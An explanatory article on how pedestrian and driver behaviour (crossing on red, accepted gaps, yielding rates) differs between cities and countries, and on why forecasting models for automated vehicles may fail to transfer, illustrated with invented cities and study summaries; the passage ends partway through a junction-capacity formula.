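# How pedestrian and driver behavior differs between cities and countries, and whether models that predict it transfer

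## What does it mean for behavior to differ between cities, and for a model to fail to transfer?

Automated vehicles rely on models that predict what the people around them will do next, such as whether a pedestrian will step off the curb or an oncoming driver will give way. Developers usually train these models on recordings from a few cities and then use them in others. People in the new cities may cross roads, yield and take gaps in traffic differently, so the predictions may be wrong.

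A pedestrian is standing at an unmarked crossing on a two-lane street with no traffic light. A car passes, and the next vehicle, which is automated, will arrive six seconds later. A brisk walker can cross in that time, but with little to spare. The vehicle has to predict whether the pedestrian will cross. It could injure someone if it wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will wait, while the opposite error would make it brake for a person who never leaves the curb.

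### What a forecaster takes in and puts out

A forecaster is a model that makes this kind of prediction about another road user. It outputs either a yes-or-no intention, usually with a probability, or a path, which is a list of future positions. A driving policy is a different kind of model, which chooses the automated vehicle's own movements.

Inputs vary more. Path forecasters typically take in 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's past positions and predict the next 4.8 seconds. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* that many of these forecasters include no explicit information about the cars. Intention forecasters often work from video, using the pedestrian's appearance, posture and surroundings. Zhang and colleagues' own models instead use measurements of how long the pedestrian has waited, how fast the pedestrian walks,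 how many gaps the pedestrian has let pass and how long the largest of those gaps was. The choice of inputs matters a good deal for transfer, because a forecaster can respond only to differences between cities that show up in its inputs.

For intentions, the simplest score is the share of cases the forecaster gets right. A finer score is calibration, which measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of every 100 pedestrians given a 70% chance of crossing, about 70 should cross. For paths, the usual score is displacement error, the distance in meters between predicted and actual positions. Researchers either average it over the path (ADE) or take it at the end (FDE). Suppose a forecaster predicts that the pedestrian in the scene will set off at once at 1.4 meters per second, but the pedestrian stays put. After 4.8 seconds the prediction is off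 by 6.7 m, nearly the width of a two-lane street, and the average error over that time is 3.4 m.

### Gaps and yielding

An accepted gap is the time, in seconds, between two passing vehicles when a pedestrian or driver goes between them. It is easy to measure with a camera and a clock, but it depends on the traffic as well as the person. Someone who crosses in a 12-second gap on a quiet street might also have accepted a 6-second gap.

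The critical gap, which is meant to describe the person, is the gap length at which that person is as likely to go as to wait. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it in several ways. *A method for estimating pedestrian critical gap using microsimulation* (Bandeira, Expósito Martín and Castro Neto, 2021) describes three existing methods. One of them, Raff's, finds the length at which the number of shorter accepted gaps equals the number of longer rejected gaps. Another uses the width of the road and walking speed, and needs no observed gaps. There is no reason to expect these methods to agree, so critical gaps from two cities can be safely compared only if both were estimated by the same method.

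The yielding rate is the share of drivers who slow or stop for a pedestrian waiting to cross. It matters alongside the gap measures because a pedestrian doesn't need a gap if the driver stops. If drivers decide independently and 20% of them yield, the chance that at least one of the next three will stop is 49%. If 80% yield, the chance is 99%. The law is a poor guide to the yielding rate. US drivers must yield to pedestrians at marked and unmarked crosswalks in most circumstances, but how often they do varies considerably, according to the National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022), a handbook for traffic planners.

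### A formula for the critical gap

The simplest account of the critical gap is the time it takes to walk across plus something to spare:

critical gap = L/S + F

Here L is the width of the road in meters, S the walking speed in meters per second, and F a safety margin in seconds. The National Academies handbook has the same formula with fixed defaults, a walking speed of 3.5 feet (about 1.1 m) per second and 3 seconds to start up and clear the far side. For a road 7 m wide, that comes to about 9.6 seconds. Planners use the result to estimate how long pedestrians will have to wait. Bandeira and colleagues point out that it is weaker as a prediction of what a particular person will do, because it doesn't account for local characteristics such as the flow of traffic or how aggressive pedestrians are. The remedy here is to let F vary from place to place, so that it covers reaction time, the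 spare seconds people want before the next car arrives, and any effect of local habits.

People do not all switch from waiting to walking at exactly the critical gap. A logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, describes the change:

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(g − c)))

In this expression, g is the available gap, c is the critical gap and k sets how steep the curve is. When g equals c, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, which matches the definition of the critical gap. With k = 1.5 per second, 82% of pedestrians accept a gap one second longer than the critical gap, and 18% accept one that is a second shorter.

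Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar (2021), in *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks*, use a curve of the same form, and the steepness they fitted to video of a crosswalk in Tehran is of the same order as 1.5. Their exponent also has terms besides the gap, including waiting time, walking speed and whether the driver yields. The simpler version omits these terms and the next gap, which matters if a pedestrian can see that a better one is coming. It is still enough to tell two kinds of difference apart.

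### Three invented cities

The following cities are hypothetical. In all of them, pedestrians walk at 1.4 m/s, k is 1.5 per second, and the available gap is six seconds, as in the opening scene.

In City A, the road is 7 m wide and pedestrians want a safety margin of 0.5 seconds. Walking across takes 5 seconds, so the critical gap is 5.5 seconds, and 68% of pedestrians cross. City B has the same road, but its pedestrians want a margin of 2 seconds. The critical gap rises to 7 seconds and 18% cross. City C's pedestrians are exactly like City A's, but their road is 9.8 m wide. They need 7 seconds to walk across, so the critical gap is 7.5 seconds and 10% cross.

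A developer trains a forecaster in City A, the source city, and uses it in the other two, the target cities. If the forecaster has learned City A's rule perfectly, its predictions depend on whether road width is among its inputs.

| City | Road width | Safety margin | Critical gap | Pedestrians who cross | Forecast with road width | Forecast without road width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 m | 0.5 s | 5.5 s | 68% | 68% | 68% |
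| B | 7 m | 2 s | 7 s | 18% | 68% | 68% |
| C | 9.8 m | 0.5 s | 7.5 s | 10% | 10% | 68% |

A model that uses road width as an input is right in City C but badly wrong in City B, even though the two cities look much the same to someone watching from the curb. In both, most people let the six-second gap go by.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is the machine-learning term for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If x is the situation a forecaster observes (the gap, the road width) and y is what the pedestrian does, a shift can change how often each situation occurs, P(x), how people respond to it, P(y|x), or both.

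In covariate shift, the situations change, but people respond to a given situation in the same way. For example, wide roads are more common in City C than in City A, but pedestrians from both cities would behave the same way on them. In concept shift, people respond differently to the same observed situation. For example, people in City B behave differently from people in City A even when the gap and the road are the same.

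Covariate shift and concept shift call for different remedies. Under covariate shift, the outcomes in the old data are still right for the new place, and a developer can often do well by giving more weight to the training examples that resemble it. For concept shift, where the old outcomes are wrong for the new place, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, recommend either collecting new examples with their outcomes there or finding further inputs that make the relationship stable again. In City B that could mean filming what local pedestrians do, or adding an input that stands in for the margin, perhaps the length of the gaps they have rejected.

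Concept shift is also harder to notice. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case, in which the inputs stay exactly the same but every label flips, so nobody could detect the change from the inputs alone. A survey of City B's roads and traffic would likewise find nothing unusual. To detect the shift, someone has to observe how pedestrians there behave.

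This problem is less pressing for the parts of a vehicle that recognize objects, because a pedestrian in a picture is labeled a pedestrian in any country. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that image labels tend to stay consistent from place to place, while concept shift is common in tabular data with missing variables. Predicting an action from a few measurements of the scene is closer to the tabular case.

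Missing variables can also produce concept shift. The forecaster without road width predicts that 68% will cross in City C, but 10% do. Its input, a six-second gap, is the same as at home, but the response is different. This is concept shift by definition, even though the people of Cities A and C are alike in every respect. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) traces many shifts to hidden variables of this kind. One of its examples is a model that predicts from a household's attributes whether it receives food stamps. Eligibility rules differ between US states, so the same household can have different outcomes in different states. Concept shift therefore depends on which inputs the model uses, and finding it does not by itself prove that two populations have different habits.

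The forecaster used in City C could be right only if it had learned the effect of road width from City A's data. If every road in City A were 7 m wide, no pedestrian there would have faced a 9.8 m crossing, and the data could not show whether the two populations respond to it alike. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift is undefined for such situations. They propose pairing situations in one place with similar ones in the other and comparing the responses within each pair. Cai and colleagues restrict the comparison to situations that are common in both places.

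Most moves between real cities change both the road and the people, which makes it hard to say how much of a difference in behavior is due to each. A fourth invented city has a road of 9.8 m and a margin of 2 seconds. Its critical gap is 9 seconds, and 1% of its pedestrians take the six-second gap, against 68% in City A. If the road changes first, it accounts for the fall from 68% to 10%, and the margin accounts only for the rest. If the margin changes first, it accounts for the fall from 68% to 18%. Both accounts are correct, so anyone stating how much of the difference is due to people has to choose a baseline.

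### Left and right

Some differences between places are pure conventions, unrelated to caution or road width. The textbook case is driving on the left or on the right. The philosopher David Lewis analyzed a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, an account summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's central example as a game in which two players each choose A or B and receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Similarly, two oncoming drivers do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide head-on if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

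Performing well in the source city does not protect a model against this. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, warn that self-driving cars trained together in a virtual environment may learn to avoid one another but still drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they enter. The correct side is easy to look up, but a safety margin of two seconds is not in any highway code.

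Who goes first at an unmarked crossing seems to depend partly on convention and partly on caution. The driver and the pedestrian would each rather the other waited, but both prefer either order to a crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game with this partial conflict an impure coordination problem. If that description is right, one city could settle into a habit of cars stopping and another into a habit of pedestrians waiting, and each habit would last as long as both sides kept to it. A small F might then reflect either boldness or well-founded trust that drivers will brake.

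### Two separate questions

Researchers can measure how much people differ between cities without using a model, by measuring gaps and yielding in several places, and such measurements have found differences. To measure how much accuracy a model loses in a new city, researchers train it in a source city, test it in a target city, and compare the scores. This is called zero-shot transfer when the model has had no training on the target city. Models do lose accuracy in these tests, but the size of the loss is an unreliable measure of how much the people differ, and the invented cities show why.

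A model can fail to transfer even when people behave the same in both cities, as the forecaster without road width does in City C. It can also predict well in a city where people behave differently. In both City A and City B, almost nobody crosses on a three-second gap, and more than 95% cross on a nine-second gap. Pedestrians in the two cities differ only on the gaps in between, so a forecaster from City A would lose little accuracy in City B if the test were made up mostly of very short and very long gaps, even though the two populations' safety margins differ by a second and a half.

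A model's score can also change because some cases are easier to predict. When the forecaster with road width must give a yes-or-no prediction for the six-second gap, it predicts "go" in City A and is right 68% of the time. It uses the same rule in City C, but there it predicts "wait" and is right 90% of the time because the case is easier. Many published tests are also cross-dataset evaluations, in which researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on another, whatever the reason the two differ. The second dataset may come from another country, but it may equally come from a different camera mounted at a different height, and different people may have decided what counts as "about to cross."

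## How differently do pedestrians cross the road?

The clearest difference that researchers have found between pedestrians in different places is at red lights.

### Red lights in France and Japan

Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed crosswalks with signals at three sites in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan. They recorded each site for an hour a day on six days, left out cyclists and tourists, and scored every crossing in randomly chosen ten-minute periods. Of the 5,445 crossings, 3,814 were in Strasbourg. Pedestrians crossed against the light in 41.9% of the Strasbourg crossings and 2.1% of those in Nagoya.

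These percentages include people who arrived on green and had no red light to disobey, so they depend partly on how long each light stays red. Among people who arrived on red, 76.3% crossed against the light in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya. Counting only these people lowers the ratio between the cities from about 20 to 1 to about 13 to 1, but increases the difference from 40 percentage points to 71. The percentages for people who arrived on red are the relevant ones for a vehicle approaching someone standing at a red light.

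All the sites had a speed limit of 50 km/h, none had a button for pedestrians to press, and walking speeds did not differ significantly. But Strasbourg's roads had two or four lanes, while Nagoya's had between one and six. People were less likely to cross on red where there were more lanes, so the six-lane site probably lowers Nagoya's rate, but not by much. That site had about a sixth of the combined pedestrian flow at the four Nagoya sites, so even if nobody there crossed on red, leaving it out would raise the city's rate only to about 2.5%. Vehicle traffic is harder to rule out as an explanation. A red light is much easier to ignore on an empty street than on a busy one, and the published list of sites gives pedestrian flow but no vehicle counts.

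An earlier study by some of the same researchers used more closely matched streets. *Culture Influences Pedestrian Behavior at Crosswalks, Study Says* (Miller, 2013) reports that they compared one marked and one unmarked crossing in Strasbourg with one of each in Inuyama, Japan. Street width, traffic volume and speed limit were nearly identical. At the crossings with lights, 67% of pedestrians in Strasbourg and 7% in Inuyama crossed on red. At the unmarked crossings, pedestrians waited for a gap between cars of at least 9 seconds in Strasbourg and at least 16 in Inuyama.

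These crossings had no signals, so respect for signals can't explain the difference. Pedestrians responded differently on similar streets, as would be expected under concept shift. The difference of seven seconds is also far larger than the 1.5 seconds between the critical gaps of the invented Cities A and B. A model trained in Strasbourg would probably predict that a pedestrian in Inuyama would cross in a 12-second gap, when the pedestrian would probably wait. But the study had only one unmarked crossing in each city, so anything peculiar to either street, such as a bend that hides approaching cars, would look like a difference between the French and the Japanese.

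The higher rate of crossing on red in France does not seem to come with many more road deaths. Pelé and colleagues cite 5.5 road deaths a year per 100,000 people in France and 4.7 in Japan, about 30% of them pedestrians. People who cross on red may still be watching for cars.

### Following other people

When the light turned green, the first person to leave the curb set off sooner in Strasbourg than in Nagoya, but the others followed more quickly in Nagoya. When the light was red, twice as many pedestrians followed someone across in Strasbourg as in Nagoya. The few who followed in Nagoya set off sooner than those in Strasbourg.

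Some pedestrians who start crossing on red slow or stop, then either turn back or hurry over. Régnier, Dasnon and colleagues studied this hesitation in *The light is red*. It lasted longer in Japan than in France, and in Japan it seemed to occur when the pedestrian was following others.

Part 2 of *Decision-Making Processes Underlying Pedestrian Behaviors at Signalized Crossings* (Pelé, Deneubourg and Sueur, 2019) simulates rules that people might follow when others cross on red. Under the simplest rule, everyone decides alone. Under another, the chance of crossing rises with the number of people already crossing. The last rule divides the number crossing by the number still waiting, and the researchers report it only for Japan.

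| Share crossing on red | French men | French women | Japanese men | Japanese women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 46% | 38% | 2% | 2% |
| Everyone decides alone | 24% | 19% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| People respond to those crossing | 50% | 50% | 12% | 4% |
| People respond to those crossing and those waiting | – | – | 2% | 2% |

French pedestrians come closest to the rule that counts only people already crossing. For Japanese pedestrians, that rule predicts too much crossing, and it fits better when changed so that people still waiting discourage others from crossing. If two people have stepped out on red and six are still on the curb, a model trained in Strasbourg that counts only the two would overestimate how many of the six will follow in Nagoya. The evidence for the Japanese rule is thin because few people in Nagoya crossed on red and the researchers tuned the strength of imitation to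 fit the data.

Pelé and colleagues also argue that people are more law-abiding when others are present. Lone pedestrians in the earlier study crossed on red more often (67% in France and 6.9% in Japan) than pedestrians in general did in the later one (41.9% and 2.1%). This comparison is weak because the lone Japanese pedestrians were in a different city, and because the later French rate rises to 76.3%, above the rate for lone pedestrians, if one counts only people who arrived on red.

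### Dashcam video from around the world

In *Pedestrian Planet*, Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy (2025) cover far more places with a single procedure. They started with CROWD, a collection of 4,122 hours of YouTube dashcam video from 233 countries and territories. After removing places with too little footage or too few crossings, they had 3,389 hours of video and 109,245 crossings from 124 countries and territories.

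Their software finds each person in the video and tracks them from frame to frame. It counts a crossing when someone moves from the left 45% of the frame to the right 45%, or the other way. Filters then remove riders and people who only appear to cross because the car is turning.

Alam and colleagues convert pixels into meters using the average height of people in each country. If the average is 1.70 m and a person's image is 170 pixels tall, each pixel stands for one centimeter, so a track of 400 pixels becomes 4 m. The scale is wrong for anyone much taller or shorter than average. A child 1.2 m tall would seem to walk about 40% faster than they really do.

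Besides speed, the study measures crossing initiation time, which is how long a pedestrian stands still before setting off. The software checks the person's position three times a second and adds up the time without movement. Averaged across countries, initiation time was 3.18 seconds and crossing speed was 1.20 m/s. Pedestrians in China were the quickest on both measures, at 1.61 seconds and 1.69 m/s. Pedestrians in Qatar took the longest to start (6.44 seconds), and those in Chile walked the slowest (0.88 m/s).

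Pedestrians in Bangladesh and the Netherlands have almost the same average initiation time, 3.42 and 3.40 seconds. Alam and colleagues point out that Dutch pedestrians have clear priority at well-built crossings, while people in Bangladesh often have to look for a gap in traffic, and may speed up or stop partway to let vehicles pass. Similar averages don't mean that a forecaster could use the same cues in both countries, because Dutch pedestrians may be waiting for a driver to stop and Bangladeshi pedestrians for a gap.

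The dashcam method measures pedestrians' hesitation and speed, but not the gaps they accept, because it does not record how many seconds away the next vehicle was. A long hesitation might therefore reflect a cautious pedestrian or an unbroken line of cars. The software also cannot detect lane markings or the edges of the road. The method discards hesitations of less than a second, which removes people who step out without pausing. If half the people in a city stepped out without pausing and the rest waited three seconds, the city would have the same average as one where everybody waited three seconds.

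Measurements by hand also cast some doubt on the country figures. In the dashcam data, pedestrians cross at 0.88 m/s in Japan and 1.14 m/s in France. But when Pelé and colleagues timed 20 people at each of their sites, the averages were similar in the two cities, ranging from 0.98 to 1.15 m/s in Nagoya and from 0.96 to 1.11 m/s in Strasbourg. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results disagree with earlier publications, and that their software sometimes mistakes cyclists for pedestrians, which raises the measured speeds. The amount of footage also ranges from 708 hours for the United States to 39 minutes for Niger.

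National statistics account for little of the variation in crossing speed. Pedestrians crossed slightly more slowly in countries with higher income inequality (a rank correlation of −0.19) and slightly faster in countries with more traffic deaths (0.18). Each of these statistics accounts for 3% or 4% of the variation in the countries' rankings. Median age accounts for about 10%, with pedestrians crossing more slowly in countries with older populations (−0.31).

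Countries where people hesitated longer also had slightly slower crossings (correlation −0.18), which Alam and colleagues tentatively attribute to caution. But the correlation is between national averages, so it does not show that individuals who hesitate longer also walk more slowly. Within Europe, the correlation is close to zero (0.08).

### Gaps in dense traffic

Studies that measure gaps in traffic usually cover one or two cities. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, summarizes dozens of them. In one, Pawar and Patil filmed 140 pedestrians at two crosswalks on four-lane divided roads in Mumbai and Kolhapur, India. The median accepted gap was 4.1 to 4.8 seconds, and the critical gap was 3.6 to 4.3 seconds, depending on the estimation method.

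These gaps are too short to cross the road at an ordinary walking pace. If each half of the divided road is 7 m wide, crossing it at 1.4 m/s takes 5 seconds. Subtracting that from the critical gap leaves a safety margin of −1.4 to −0.7 seconds, so the next vehicle would arrive while the pedestrian was still in the road. Pedestrians who accept these gaps may run, count on the driver to slow down, or cross one lane at a time. Crossing a single 3.5 m lane takes only 2.5 seconds, which leaves an ordinary margin of 1.1 to 1.8 seconds.

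*Children Crossing Streets*, an article on pedestrian safety in different countries, describes such crossings as common in low- and middle-income countries. Pedestrians often can't wait for a gap long enough to walk through at a normal pace, so they enter gaps that they think will give the driver room to stop, slow down or swerve. They must decide quickly, often guessing what the driver will do. On wide roads, they may cross one lane and then judge the next from the middle of the road.

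Researchers call crossing a road lane by lane a rolling crossing. At five six-lane crosswalks in Wuhan, China, 66% of pedestrians crossed this way, 23% crossed in two stages and 11% went straight over, according to the summary by Ye and colleagues. In a study of 546 pedestrians at six intersections in Dhaka, Bangladesh, Zafri and colleagues found that rolling was more likely in heavy traffic, when the available gaps were small, and at uncontrolled intersections. It was also more common among younger people and larger groups. Studies in Mumbai and Kuala Lumpur link rolling to accepting smaller gaps in traffic.

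Rolling may be partly a local habit, but it is also a sensible response to a wide, busy road. In Wuhan it became more common as the number of lanes increased. We can't tell from counts on such roads how the same people would cross a quiet two-lane street. Whatever its cause, rolling is a problem for a model that treats a crossing as one decision about the whole road. The model might wrongly predict that a pedestrian will wait because the far lane is full, and then that the same pedestrian will keep walking instead of stopping between lanes.

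Waiting has a less predictable effect. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) lists impatience as a representative crossing behavior, meaning that people accept shorter gaps the longer they wait. Kadali and colleagues found this on a six-lane street in Mumbai. Pawar and Yadav, however, found that longer waits went with a lower chance of accepting a gap at crosswalks in Mumbai and Kolhapur. Both results could be right, because the people who have waited longest may be the most cautious, having already turned down gaps that others took. Waiting time is one of the inputs to Zhang and colleagues' forecasters, and what it predicts may depend on which pedestrians are still waiting.

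### The same street in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers put people from different countries on the same street, as in the German and Japanese data that Zhang and colleagues used. Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, tested 15 people in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, and 15 in Sydney, Australia. Each stood at a virtual crosswalk with a group of simulated pedestrians while an automated vehicle approached. The vehicle braked gently and stopped, braked hard and stopped, or braked too weakly to stop before the crosswalk. The group crossed early, waited until the vehicle had nearly finished braking, or waited until it had stopped. Each participant faced all nine combinations of vehicle and group behavior.

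The researchers measured how far away the vehicle was when the participant stepped into its lane. In most of the combinations, Spanish participants stepped out while the vehicle was farther away. The researchers read this as boldness, because it meant entering the road before it was clear that the vehicle would stop. The difference was clear whenever the vehicle braked gently, but when it braked hard, the result depended on what the group did.

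When the vehicle braked gently, participants in both cities tended to cross early if the group did. When the vehicle did not yield, Spanish participants still entered the road sooner with a daring group, but Australian participants did not. Yet the Australians reported being more influenced by the other pedestrians in most combinations of vehicle and group behavior.

Fifteen people are too few to represent a city, let alone a country. 60% of the Sydney participants were of Asian origin, and the two groups used different headsets. Traffic keeps right in Spain and left in Australia, so if both groups saw the same two-way street, vehicles would have been on the unfamiliar side for one of them.

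Distances and times measured in virtual reality may not match those on real streets either. Angulo and colleagues studied a crosswalk in Virginia and found a critical gap of 5.1 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in virtual reality. That difference of almost two seconds is larger than many of the differences between places.

### Differences within a city

Pedestrians notice that habits vary within a country. French participants in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* thought crossing seemed safer in Brest than in Paris. Critical gaps can vary even within one city. Alver and colleagues filmed 498 pedestrians at two unmarked crossing places in Izmir, Turkey. The critical gap was 4.1 seconds in the Bornova district, while in Şirinyer it was 6.2 seconds for the first lane and 5.7 for the second. An earlier study of people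 crossing illegally near overpasses in Izmir found critical gaps of 3 to 3.3 seconds for the near lane.

Gaps within Izmir alone therefore vary by about three seconds. The critical gaps from India and Virginia differ by at most 1.5 seconds, and some of that may be due to different methods. The contrast between Bornova and Şirinyer, both in Izmir, is probably more reliable because it comes from a single study. Physical barriers may partly explain it, since pedestrians accepted smaller gaps where there was a barrier.

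Hesitation also varies within countries between day and night. In the dashcam data, pedestrians in Brazil took 3.31 seconds longer to start crossing at night than by day, while those in Japan took 2.53 seconds longer by day. Both differences are larger than the standard deviation of the country averages, which is 0.87 seconds. Some of this may be measurement error, since Alam and colleagues required only 100 crossings for each period. In the United States and China, day and night differed by less than 0.05 seconds.

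In the data used for the simulations, 46% of men and 38% of women in Strasbourg crossed on red, compared with 2% of both in Nagoya. Road width also affects when people cross. Part 1 of the same work, *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossing* (Pelé, Deneubourg and Sueur, 2018), examines the leader, the first person to leave the curb. On two-lane roads, leaders who crossed on red set off an average of 17 seconds before the light changed, compared with only 3 seconds on four-lane roads. The only four-lane site was in Strasbourg, so French pedestrians, too, held back until much closer to the light change on a wide road.

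Even so, 43% of the French men and 55% of the French women who led a crossing set off more than four seconds before green. Only two Japanese men and two Japanese women did. The difference in crossing on red between these French and Japanese cities is much larger than the differences measured within either one. The gaps in traffic that pedestrians accept, and how much they hesitate, can vary as much between two streets in one city, or between day and night in one country, as between two countries. Few of the comparisons below used matched sites.

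| Measure | Places | Sample | Result | Matched sites? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing on red | Strasbourg; Nagoya | 5,445 crossings at 7 sites | 41.9%; 2.1% | Partly: same speed limit, different widths | Pelé and colleagues |
| Crossing on red | Strasbourg; Inuyama | One marked crossing per city | 67%; 7% | Yes | Miller |
| Shortest gap used | Strasbourg; Inuyama | One unmarked crossing per city | 9 s; 16 s | Yes | Miller |
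| Time to start | 124 countries and territories | 109,245 crossings in the dataset | Mean 3.18 s; range 1.61 to 6.44 s | No | Alam and colleagues |
| Crossing speed | 124 countries and territories | 109,245 crossings in the dataset | Mean 1.20 m/s; range 0.88 to 1.69 m/s | No | Alam and colleagues |
| Distance to vehicle on entering the lane | Alcalá de Henares; Sydney | 15 people per city | Larger for Spanish participants in most combinations | Yes: same virtual street | Martín Serrano and colleagues |
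| Critical gap | Mumbai and Kolhapur; Virginia | 140 people; 153 people | 3.6 to 4.3 s; 5.1 s | No: separate studies | Ye and colleagues |
| Critical gap | Two districts of Izmir | 498 people | 4.1 s; 5.7 to 6.2 s | No: same study, different roads | Ye and colleagues |

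## How differently do drivers yield, merge and take gaps?

Pedestrians depend on gaps in traffic only where drivers do not stop for them. In published counts, the share of drivers who stop ranges from under 10% to over 50%, but part of that variation comes from which crossings researchers chose and how they counted.

### Yielding where there is no signal

In Qatar, the law requires drivers to stop for pedestrians at marked crosswalks, and those who don't may be fined 300 riyals (about $83). For *Road Users' Behavior at Marked Crosswalks on Channelized Right-Turn Lanes at Intersections* (2019), Muley, Kharbeche and colleagues filmed five of these crosswalks in Doha, all on lanes that take right-turning traffic around an intersection. Only 15.4% of drivers who met a waiting pedestrian yielded. The rate was 28.4% at an intersection among shops and 5.1% at one near parks and museums. The researchers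 suggest that drivers yield more often where they are used to seeing people cross.

The overall yielding rate also depends on whether one counts pedestrians or drivers. If four drivers pass a waiting pedestrian and the fifth stops, the pedestrian has met a yielding driver, but only one driver in five has yielded. In the Doha data, drivers yielded to 197 pedestrians, or 20% of those who faced a moving vehicle. In the breakdown by vehicle type, the same 197 cases are 9% of 2,125 vehicles.

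Drivers in Ankara, Turkey, seem far more willing to stop. In *Yielding the Right of The Way*, Demir, Dönmez and colleagues (2020) report that drivers yielded in 48% of the 1,140 encounters they observed between one driver and one pedestrian at six crosswalks. The rate was 58% at one crosswalk and 29% at another, although both were on straight roads in the same largely self-contained road network. Only the first was raised, but across all six sites raised crosswalks made no clear difference. Taxi drivers yielded less often than drivers of passenger cars (31% against 51%).

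Other researchers have also found that yielding depends on the site. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Understanding Factors That Influence Driver Yielding to Pedestrians* (2024) summarizes data from 18 intersections, where vehicle speed, the type of pedestrian and the road design all affected yielding. Phetoudom and Mako, of Széchenyi István University in Hungary, found that drivers yielded most on two-lane roads with many pedestrians, and much less at some sites where wide lanes encouraged speeding.

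The best site in Doha and the worst in Ankara differ by less than one percentage point. Doha's crosswalks were also in a difficult place, on right-turn lanes where drivers may be watching the traffic ahead for a chance to merge.

Kurt, İskender and Gürbüz (2021), in *Sinyalize Olmayan Yaya Geçitlerinde Sürücü Davranışlarının Yayalara İlk Geçiş Hakkının Verilmesi Açısından*, staged crossings at one crosswalk in Istanbul and one in Trabzon province, on the same day of the week and at the same hours, with 100 attempts for each type of pedestrian. Drivers stopped for 50% of lone pedestrians in Istanbul and 45% in Trabzon, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The difference was much larger for children aged 6 to 12 (66% and 38%). In Trabzon, drivers stopped for 32% of men in casual clothes and 54% of men in formal clothes, a larger difference than the one between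 the two cities for lone pedestrians.

Cangut and Alver's *Machine Learning-Based Pedestrian Intention Prediction Models for Collision Warning at Unsignalized Crosswalks* (2026) gives a lower yielding rate of 29%, apparently for Turkey as a whole. The abstract states the figure without a citation, and the recordings analyzed in the paper come from North America and Europe, so the figure's origin is unclear. It may come from the Izmir study by Alver and colleagues, *Evaluation of pedestrian critical gap and crossing speed at midblock crossing* (2021), which attributes the risks pedestrians face there to drivers who do not yield. It is also close to a count by the daily Milliyet, which found that three in ten vehicles gave way at busy points in Istanbul, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Drivers overlook pedestrians at crosswalks*. Most of the rates from Ankara, Istanbul and Trabzon are higher,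 so 29% would be a poor default for the country.

Measured yielding rates can depend as much on which encounters are counted as on the city. *Modeling Factors Influencing Motorcycle Riders' Decision When Facing Pedestrians* (Sutantaviboon and Kanitpong, 2026) cites a finding by the organization ThaiRoads that only 8% of motorcyclists yielded at midblock crosswalks without signals. In the paper's own recordings of 1,957 motorcyclists at eight such crosswalks in Bangkok, 54% stopped. The researchers counted only riders who met a pedestrian already stepping into the road, and excluded those who changed lanes or passed behind the pedestrian without stopping. Both figures could be right if ThaiRoads also counted riders who passed people waiting on the curb.

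| Place | Crossings without signals | Sample | Drivers who yielded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doha | 5 marked crosswalks on right-turn lanes | 1,620 pedestrians | 15.4%; 5.1% to 28.4% by site | Muley and colleagues |
| Ankara | 6 crosswalks, speed limits of 30 to 50 km/h | 1,140 encounters | 48%; 29% to 58% by site | Demir and colleagues |
| Istanbul | 1 crosswalk | 100 staged attempts per type of pedestrian | 46% to 72% by type | Kurt and colleagues |
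| Trabzon | 1 crosswalk | 100 staged attempts per type of pedestrian | 32% to 63% by type | Kurt and colleagues |
| Bangkok | 8 midblock crosswalks | 1,957 motorcyclists | 54%, once a pedestrian had stepped out | Sutantaviboon and Kanitpong |
| China | Marked crosswalks | Not given | 3.5% to 8.6% | Cited by Muley and colleagues |
| France | Marked crosswalks | Not given | About 50% | Cited by Muley and colleagues |

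China and France differ by more than 40 points. Sites within Doha or Ankara differ by less than that, so the choice of site alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. Different definitions might explain it, since the two figures for Thai motorcyclists are 46 points apart.

The difference matters for prediction even if it comes entirely from the right-turn lanes rather than the drivers. If drivers decide independently, the chance that at least one of the next three will stop is 39% at the Doha rate and 86% at the Ankara rate. A model trained in Ankara would therefore predict that a waiting pedestrian in Doha will get across much sooner than is likely.

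### Gaps at junctions and roundabouts

A driver waiting to enter a roundabout or turn out of a side road has a critical gap, just as a pedestrian at the curb does. Traffic engineers need to know it because it largely determines how many vehicles can join the traffic.

Suppose that cars on the main road pass at random, at an average rate of q per second, and that there is always a queue on the side road. The driver at the front needs a gap at least as long as the critical gap, t_c. Each further driver who follows through the same gap needs an extra t_f seconds, called the follow-up time. The chance that a gap lasts at least t seconds is exp(−qt). Adding up the chances for the first driver, the second, the third and so on gives the average number who enter per gap. Multiplying by q, the number of gaps per second, gives the capacity of the side road in vehicles per second:

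capacity = q × exp(−q·t_c) / (1 − exp(−q·t_f))

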